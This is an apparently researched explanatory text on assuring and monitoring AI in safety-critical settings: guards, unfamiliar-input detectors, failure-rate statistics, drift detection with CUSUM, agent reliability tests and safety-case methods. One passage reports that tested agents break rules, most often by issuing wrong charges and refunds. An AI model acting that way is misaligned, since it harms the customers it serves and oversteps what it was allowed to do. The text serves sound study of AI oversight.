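The drone's guard needs only a position and speed, which conventional instruments can supply. A guard for a vision-based landing system might need the runway's location, and a guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians. If the guard gets this information from the same network as the main AI, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if the guard can work without AI.

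Sometimes designers can change the task to make this possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which no longer needs sophisticated AI perception if it runs on its own isolated track.

Where that is impractical, engineers can give the guard separate sensors or a simpler way of interpreting sensor data. The main AI needs to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict how each will move, but the guard may only need to detect that something is there and keep a safe distance from it. The two systems' views of the scene will sometimes differ, though, which can cause false alarms.

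Combining sensors badly can also waste good information. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an other or unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a particularly poor way of combining sensors. Manufacturers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure them.

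Another proposal is to divide the operating envelope into very narrow parts, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In dense traffic, radar and emergency braking might be enough. On a motorway, the guard could use cameras to look further ahead, interpret the images without AI, and reduce speed earlier. Each guard can be simpler and cause fewer false alarms than one that has to work everywhere. But another component must recognise which conditions apply, and engineers have to assure it too. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to make that possible.

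### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could stop relying on the network when a detector flags an unfamiliar input. Some designs detect such inputs by predicting the next sensor readings and reacting when the prediction is badly wrong. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a car the system has been tracking suddenly disappears. The system infers that an undetected vehicle, perhaps a white lorry against clouds, may be blocking the view, so it looks for the lorry and drives more cautiously. A detector for single images cannot use such predictions, so it has to estimate how much each image differs from the training data.

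Such detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs and raise false alarms on some familiar ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. In an invented example, a hospital has 100,000 scans, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, and its detector misses 10% of the unfamiliar scans and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. It correctly flags 900 scans and wrongly flags 4,950, so about 85% of its alarms are false. A less sensitive setting would give staff fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scans.

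The hospital also needs to know whether the network misreads the 100 scans that the detector misses. The detector treats these scans as ordinary, and the network may too, so both could fail on the same scans.

A detector's error rates, like a network's, can differ between settings. Gorbett and colleagues tested a related detector, which looks for false statements that two models have both accepted. On the kinds of data used to train it, their best version ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, the figure fell to 64–66%. These were short statements rather than scans, so the percentages do not apply to hospitals. But a hospital that buys a detector for unfamiliar scans has the same reason to test it on its own patients, including types of case that the developer did not use.

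### Medical answers that no simple check can catch

Some AI outputs are easier to check than to produce. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if an assured conventional tool can verify a plan or a design, it does not matter how the AI arrived at it. Medical outputs vary widely in this respect:

| AI output | Possible simple check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Compare it with the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function | A permitted dose of the wrong drug |
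| Radiotherapy plan | Recalculate the dose to each outlined organ | An organ outlined in the wrong place |
| Outline of the spinal cord | Check its length, width and continuity | A smooth, plausible outline a centimetre from the cord |
| Transcript of a consultation | Compare the drugs mentioned with the prescription record | An invented symptom |
| "No tumour" on an X-ray | None | Any missed tumour |

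The X-ray program has no simple guard because any component that could check its answer would have to read the image itself. The same is true of many diagnoses from scans, tissue samples or a patient's description of symptoms. A conventional program can confirm that the image is sharp and shows the correct part of the body, but this only rules out some causes of error.

A second AI is a weak substitute for a simpler safeguard. *ClinEdge* (2026) reports a test of seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, in which all seven failed on the same 11. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture, and in another case six recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. The cases were few and chosen to be difficult, so they are weak evidence about ordinary patients, but a hospital would most want an independent check on difficult cases.

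In healthcare, the safeguard is usually a clinician, whose errors may overlap with the AI's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

Doctors are also more likely to check a positive answer than a negative one. If the program flags a tumour, they will normally order further tests, such as a biopsy, which does not depend on the program's reading of the image. If it finds nothing and nobody else reads the image, there may be no further test until symptoms appear. A hospital can reduce this risk by having a radiologist read every image and using the program only to suggest findings the radiologist may have missed. If the program then overlooks a tumour, the patient is no worse off than without the program, provided the radiologist reads as carefully as before.

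## Measuring reliability after deployment

Once the X-ray program is in service, the hospital can count the program's mistakes on real patients instead of estimating them from a test set. Reliability, usually written R(t), is the probability that a system performs its intended function throughout a period t under stated conditions. The hospital cannot determine the program's reliability from an accuracy score, because the score does not include a period or an amount of use.

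Suppose the program is right about 99% of images and its mistakes are independent. A hospital that puts 200 images a day through it has a 13% chance of a day without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰), while a clinic with 20 images a day has an 82% chance. Suppose also that one mistake in ten is a missed disease and the rest are false alarms. If the staff count only missed disease as a failure, the chances of a day without a failure are 82% for the hospital and 98% for the clinic. The program's accuracy is the same in all four cases, but the figures differ because they depend on the definition of failure and the exposure (the amount of use over which staff count failures). A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner would get yet another figure, so a reliability claim also has to state its operating envelope, the conditions of use it covers.

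A deployed AI system usually keeps working after a failure and later fails again, so statisticians use recurrent-event models, which describe the number of failures N(t) up to time t and the rate at which new ones occur. In the simplest model, the Poisson process, the rate is constant and one failure does not affect the next. Repairs can lower the rate over time, which is called reliability growth. Butler and Finelli showed that extrapolating this growth to one failure in a billion hours is infeasible, but analysts can still use failure records to check whether the rate fell during the period they cover.

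Failures can also trigger other failures. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into the parts of a self-driving system that detect objects and work out the car's position. A model in which an error in one part raised the error rate in the others fitted the results better than models that treated each part's errors as independent.

### Self-driving disengagements per mile

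Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report the miles they drive and each "disengagement", when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The data illustrate the method well, but they are too old to show how safe these companies' cars are now.

For each company, the expected number of disengagements in month t is

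miles driven in that month × e^(α + βt).

The number α sets the starting rate, and β shows how the rate per mile changes from month to month. If β is negative, the system is becoming more reliable by this measure.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Standard error of β | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
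| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in fewer than 100,000 miles, so its rate was seven times Waymo's.

Waymo's slope of −0.021 is too close to zero to distinguish from no change. The standard error indicates how far an estimate might be from the true value by chance. A plain Poisson model gives the slope a standard error of 0.011, which puts it almost two standard errors below zero and would be weak evidence of improvement. But a Poisson model assumes that the variance of the monthly counts equals their average, and Waymo's counts were overdispersed, with about twice that variance. To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of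 2.03, which raised it to 0.016 and left the slope only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

Waymo's data are compatible with no fall and with a fall of 2.1% a month, which would add up to about 40% over two years, so they do not show that its cars failed to improve. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justifies further monitoring but not a claim of progress, while the records of Cruise and Pony AI support a claim of improvement per mile.

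Even that claim is only about disengagements, which don't directly measure danger. If a car does something hazardous and the safety driver fails to intervene, no disengagement is recorded. A company could also lower its rate by moving its tests to easier streets. Pan and colleagues say changes in routes and fleets may explain the extra variation, and their monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. They also advise against adding crashes to the count, because crashes are much rarer and more severe than disengagements.

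### Drift

A failure rate can rise even when nobody changes the software. One cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answer, that makes earlier evidence less valid. Ordinary computer monitoring may not reveal it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use look normal.

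The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which patients are likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version of the algorithm to the records of more than 5 million veterans a year. Among the 10% with the highest scores in 2016, 18.3% died or entered hospital. For the 2020 scores, the figure was 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives. The researchers found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic.

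In both years, the top 10% included about 48% of the patients who went on to die or enter hospital, so the algorithm does not seem to have become worse at recognising high-risk patients. The main change was that the proportion of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Since the algorithm always flags the top 10%, fewer deaths and admissions mean more false positives, even if it ranks patients as well as before. This effect alone would have lowered the share of flagged patients who died or entered hospital from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The fall in deaths and admissions may also explain why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most.

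### False alarms and delay

To detect drift, a hospital can compare recent figures with the expected ones and raise an alarm when the difference is large enough. Suppose the X-ray program normally makes an average of four confirmed mistakes a week, with the weekly count following a Poisson distribution, and the average then doubles to eight.

| Mistakes in a week that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the doubling |
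|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 47 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 or more | 2.4 years | 3.5 weeks |
| 12 or more | 21 years | 9 weeks |

A stricter limit gives staff fewer false alarms but leaves more patients exposed before anyone investigates. The hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for faster detection.

A weekly limit also misses a series of weeks that are each only slightly bad. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed to catch these. Each week, the hospital takes the number of mistakes, subtracts five (the expected four plus an allowance of one) and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. It investigates when the total reaches, say, eight. Weeks with 7, 8, 6 and 9 mistakes bring the total to 2, 5, 6 and 10, so the chart raises an alarm in the fourth week although no week had ten mistakes. A higher alarm level still means fewer false alarms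 but a longer delay. *AIM-CU*, a CUSUM tool for medical AI, calculates the settings from the false-alarm rate the user accepts and then estimates the delay.

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested CUSUM on breast images in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*. They charted the share of images that a cancer-detection program classified as negative. When this share shifted suddenly by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change after an average of 5 days. False alarms occurred an average of 293 days apart.

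The hospital can chart this share without waiting for confirmed diagnoses, which may take months. But the share can change for harmless reasons, such as a screening campaign that brings in healthier patients. It can also stay the same while the program gets worse, if missed cancers and false alarms increase together. Staff therefore still have to check a sample of the program's answers.

Alarm settings may not transfer from one hospital to another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used a CUSUM chart on simulated patients to look for growing differences in error rates between social groups. Missed changes and false alarms depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease. Real patients may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to tune the chart on local data.

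No chart can quickly detect a change in the rate of very rare failures. If a program causes an average of one serious failure a year and the rate doubles, the hospital should expect two in the next year, but even at the old rate there was a 26% chance of two or more. Monitoring can check a claim about common errors within weeks, but checking a claim about the rarest failures takes as long as it would in testing before approval.

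Many hospitals lack even the basic checks. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Many of these tools have only limited performance monitoring, so clinicians must judge for themselves which outputs to trust.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

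The model's "area under the curve" was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, and guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Among the patients it correctly identified, just 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert was most likely to help these patients.

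Epic, the model's developer, had reported much better performance, partly because it defined failure differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but they considered its use of billing codes to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the same model with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

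The pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the increase may have been justified, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. A drift alarm would have detected a change, but staff would still have had to check whether the alerts were wrong.

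In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different type of model and lets hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and the new version did better in all four systems.

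False alarms remained frequent. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

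These figures also depend on how doctors respond to the alerts. Ansari, Baur and Admon explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) that treatment can prevent the outcome a model predicted. If a model correctly flags 100 patients and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of them, those 40 alerts will count as false alarms. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 evaluation counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version was introduced.

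### Models that answer differently each time

Unlike the X-ray network, a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four runs each, 16 answers in all, the same five averaged 86%. Small differences in accuracy became large ones on this stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

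GPT-6.2 Astra has 97.8% accuracy and got 16 answers in a row right 92% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, it would have done so only 70% of the time. It did better because most of its mistakes were on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Asking again may expose a mistake on a prompt that the model sometimes gets right, but not on one that it always gets wrong.

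Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one model to fail, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. Individual testers also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original prompts correctly. Still, visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, which matters to anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model to read charts or instruments.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and assistance tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. They used twelve measures, grouped under four headings:

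| Property | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Low for outcomes, even in the newest models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Better match, but mixed progress in separating the two |
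| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the other tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

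The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and these scores are averaged over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, while four score 0.36. Five failures also score 1 because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy, so a high score alone doesn't show that a system performs well. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They also note that they used only two sets of tasks and had a language model judge the violations.

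Neither set of tests can replace monitoring in service, which is harder for models that produce free text. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026) finds no drift measures for such models in European AI law or medical device rules, and suggests that hospitals regularly rerun a fixed set of cases. This would reveal a change in the model but not in the patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers hospitals that use one AI to grade another's output, such as consultation notes. It proposes that clinicians check a random sample and use CUSUM to track how often they disagree with the grader. If the notes begin to omit follow-up instructions and the grader's scores stay the same, only the clinicians' checks would reveal the problem.

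### Failure reports without exposure

Suppose two hospital chat assistants each have ten reported failures. One has answered 10,000 questions and the other 10 million, so the first has a reported failure rate a thousand times higher. Public collections of AI incidents usually describe what went wrong but not how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues consider such reports useful for identifying causes and finding similar cases, but not for estimating failure rates.

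*Assuring the trustworthiness of AI in healthcare, aviation and nuclear power: the research challenges* calls for a shared repository that records each failure with its exposure and severity. No such repository exists yet for agents, and companies often don't share detailed field data.

The records also have to be specific to a version and its settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently correct answers on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Regulators can approve some changes to medical AI in advance, but the changed version still starts without a field record of its own.

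Showing that an update helped also takes many failures. Suppose an agent failed 10 times before an update and 5 times after it, with equal use in both periods. If the update had no effect, there would be a 15% chance that 5 or fewer of the 15 failures fell after the update. With 20 failures before and 10 after, the chance that 10 or fewer of the 30 fell after the update would be about 5%.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that AI developers report and analyse incidents, as safety-critical industries already do. In the United States, for example, airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The government separately collects figures on flights and hours flown, so analysts can calculate how often these events occur per flight or per hour. Crews, controllers and mechanics can also report less serious problems in confidence to a system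 run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

Because the confidential reports are voluntary, their number does not show how common a problem is, and AI incident collections have the same limitation. Aviation can estimate accident rates because it also has compulsory accident reports and reliable exposure figures. AI systems could record exposure more easily than aircraft, since software can automatically log each use and the version used. But calculating a failure rate requires both these logs and patients' outcomes, and the vendor may hold the logs while the hospital holds the outcomes.

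## Turning evidence into a safety argument

By now the hospital may have test results, training records and failure logs for its X-ray program. Someone still has to explain why this evidence supports the conclusion that the program is safe enough to use, and what could make that conclusion wrong. Engineers do this in an assurance case, which is called a "safety case" when the claim is about safety.

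The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety found that fixed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. Britain then extended safety cases to other industries, making operators responsible for identifying and controlling their own risks, according to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016).

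In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) see a similar need with AI. Functional-safety standards list measures for each integrity level, but nobody knows which measures would be equally effective for a neural network. Developers can instead use an assurance case to argue that the measures they chose are enough for a particular system.

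### A small case for the X-ray program

In this invented example, the hospital uses the program to order its queue of chest X-rays. Radiologists still read every image, but they read the flagged ones first. The main danger is that a patient with a collapsed lung waits too long, so the hospital wants to support the top claim that fewer than 2 in 100 adults with a collapsed lung wait more than an hour for a radiologist to read their X-ray.

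An image can be late because the program did not flag it, or because nobody read a flagged image in time. The hospital therefore makes a subclaim for each cause, that it delays fewer than 1 in 100 images. If both subclaims are true and nothing else causes delays, fewer than 2 in 100 images are late, so the top claim must be true. The hospital is also claiming that nothing else causes delays, and it needs separate evidence for that.

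| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses fewer than 1 in 100 collapsed lungs | It flagged all 299 test X-rays, each from a different patient | The test patients resemble future ones | Many test patients already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung, so the program may be recognising the tube |
| Radiologists read fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images late | They read 20 of 5,000 late in a trial | Collapsed lungs wait no longer than other flagged images | The trial took place only on weekdays |
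| Nothing else causes delays | Engineers traced the images' route from scanner to screen | Nobody changes the network | Images from portable scanners bypass the program |

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- **Rebutting:** a reason to think that a claim is false. A radiologist might find several collapsed lungs that the program missed last week.
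- **Undermining:** a reason to distrust the evidence. The developers might have trained the program on some of the 299 test images.
- **Undercutting:** a reason why the conclusion may not follow even from sound evidence. The program really did flag all 299 images, but if it relies on chest drains, it may miss untreated patients, who need help most.

To settle the doubt about the drains, the hospital could test the program on X-rays taken before treatment. If the program flags them all, the result refutes the defeater. If it misses many, the first subclaim is false, and the hospital must improve the program or change how the program is used. The hospital may also accept a remaining doubt if it can show the risk is negligible. Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the top claim remains unsupported until the team has settled every defeater.

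Teams can abuse this process by listing weak objections and refuting them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for dismissing an objection, so that reviewers can check them.

The hospital could draw its case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles hold the evidence. Parallelograms show how the authors divided a goal into smaller ones, and other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A neat diagram can still contain a bad argument, but it makes missing steps easier to spot. Feakins and colleagues, for instance, criticise a published case for a general-purpose AI in which the authors attached evidence directly to a claim of "no risk" of a novel cyberattack, without an argument to connect them.

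### Gathering the evidence with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for gathering evidence while developers build a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | What it produces | Example for the X-ray program |
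|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the component must meet | Flag collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets, and a check that they express the original intent | Miss fewer than 1 in 100, even if the image is rotated by up to 15 degrees |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | Images from every type of scanner, including patients without drains |
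| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The best of several candidate networks |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or proofs for each requirement | Results on new X-rays and rotated copies |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of expected errors | Results of a trial in the hospital's own queue |

At every stage, the developers also fill in a ready-made GSN pattern. Together, the completed patterns form the component's safety case. If the developers find at stage 5 that the program misses untreated patients, they return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data.

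Developers must not see the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues want the people collecting it to look for realistic cases that might make the network fail. Because these cases are not chosen at random, the hospital would need a separate random sample to estimate how often the network fails.

The labels need checking too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. When the researchers replaced majority votes with labels the specialists had agreed on, the same model's errors fell by 30%.

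AMLAS covers only the learned component, and the safety case assumes that the requirements from stage 1 are correct. The method was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. AMLAS also gives no rule for how much data is enough, so developers must make the hardest judgement themselves when they argue that their data are "sufficient".

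*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies it to an AI that recommends sepsis treatment. The braking paper counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. These examples show that teams can follow the method, but not that it makes the systems safer.

### Stricter reasoning in Assurance 2.0

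Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing that conventional cases worked poorly for systems driven by machine learning. They want nearly every step to be deductive, meaning that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. The hospital's first step is deductive because of the addition and the claim that nothing else causes delays. Assurance 2.0 calls a claim like this a "side claim".

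Authors must also separate what they measured from what they infer. "The program flagged all 299 test images" is a measurement, and "it will miss fewer than 1 in 100 future cases" is an inference. To judge how well evidence E supports a claim C, an assessor can use

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The fraction compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose that every test patient had a drain, and that the main way the claim could be false is that the program recognises only drains. The program would then flag all 299 images whether the claim was true or false. The fraction would be close to 1 and its logarithm close to zero, so a perfect score would provide almost no support for the claim.

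The aim is an "indefeasible" safety case, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. This standard is hard to meet for a neural network because engineers do not know all the features it relies on, so they cannot list every doubt about those features.

### How much confidence a case deserves

Even a small doubt about an argument can matter more than the failure rate it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the two:

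overall risk = P × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the assessor's confidence in the case. Suppose that a case supports a failure rate of one in a million, the assessor is 99% sure of it, and the rate would be one in 1,000 if the case were wrong. The overall risk is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is 11 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

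The difficulty is finding a trustworthy value for P. In most of the 12 published techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined, the assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the top claim. For nine of the techniques, they found examples that gave implausible results. The papers on the other three did not contain a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could fairly adapt.

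In one example, a system has 21 hazards. The evidence is favourable for 20 of them and strongly unfavourable for the other. One technique still scores the system's safety at 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.80 when all the evidence is favourable. If the analysts count 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

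Another technique includes the assessors' confidence that their list of hazards is complete. Reducing that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third technique uses a questionnaire that asks whether there is information about the staff's competence, so a long record of incompetence could count in favour of the safety case.

The supporting evidence was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale. The formula's answers typically differed from theirs by about one point, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the formula. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on whether it did. Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without much stronger evidence, nobody can justify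 using these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate a score only after checking the logic and resolving the defeaters, so unfavourable evidence on one hazard would stop the process before that point. They also multiply confidence in a step by confidence in its side claim. This would reduce confidence in safety to 0.09% in the example with the incomplete list of hazards.

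They no longer use their earlier formulas as general methods. One multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, so 20 subclaims at 95% each gave only 36%. Another added up the doubts, so the same 20 subclaims, each with 5% doubt, gave zero confidence. Their new method depends on how the subclaims are related. If each covers a separate share of the possible problems, the assessor averages the confidence in them. If they check for the same problem in different ways, confidence can rise.

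The average can still depend on how the argument's writers divide it. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the writers split the first into ten parts at 95% each, the average is 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because confidence in each part should be lower than in the whole. That is true of a test campaign split into ten smaller ones, but not of a group of hazards, since anyone 95% sure that all ten are under control must be at least as sure about each. Weighting the parts by their share of the risk would keep the average at 72.5%, but someone would have to estimate the shares.

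The new method therefore handles most of the counterexamples, but it does not meet the demand for evidence that its figures predict anything. Conservative Bayesian inference provides a firmer basis for claims about failure rates, although it also starts from the assessor's confidence. For now, these calculations are more useful for finding the weakest part of a safety case than for deciding whether to approve a system.

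### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and may look only for evidence that supports approval. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

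Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and see a similar danger in safety cases for the most advanced AI models. Developers often concentrate on justifying deployment once a model is finished, when it is too late to change the design. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. A hospital that began its safety case at the design stage might have considered chest drains before collecting its images.

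Independent reviewers can also help if they have the time, expertise and authority to reject a case. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised, so appointing one is not enough.

Assurance 2.0 goes further by encouraging a "counter-case", an argument that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected a related idea, the "risk case". But risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection is a weak objection to using both.

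The evidence discussed here does not establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, which argues that writing a case exposes hidden assumptions. This is a plausible argument, not a measurement of harm to patients. The experiment and survey that Graydon and Holloway discuss measured judgements and opinions, not accidents. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether confidence in past cases predicted accidents, but accidents are rare and most cases are confidential. An industry that adopts safety cases may also change its equipment, training and inspections, which would make any improvement hard to attribute to the safety cases.

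### Templates and continuously updated cases

Templates can save work and remind writers of steps they might forget. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* offered an early set in 2021. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader library, which combines three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence into patterns for common problems.

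When nobody can check a system's answers against a known truth, one pattern is for the developers to argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The hospital could similarly compare waiting times with those in its old queue. This is easier than defending an absolute limit, but it shows little if the old queue was dangerous. Lee and colleagues note that the existing systems used for comparison were often never formally certified. A template can prompt developers to choose a comparison, but they still have to judge whether it is a good one.

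A case can also go out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking each claim to its evidence so that software can reopen the claim when a monitor detects a problem. In the hospital, an alarm from the drift chart could reopen the claim that the program misses fewer than 1 in 100 collapsed lungs. The hospital would have to decide in advance whether to keep using the program while the claim is open.

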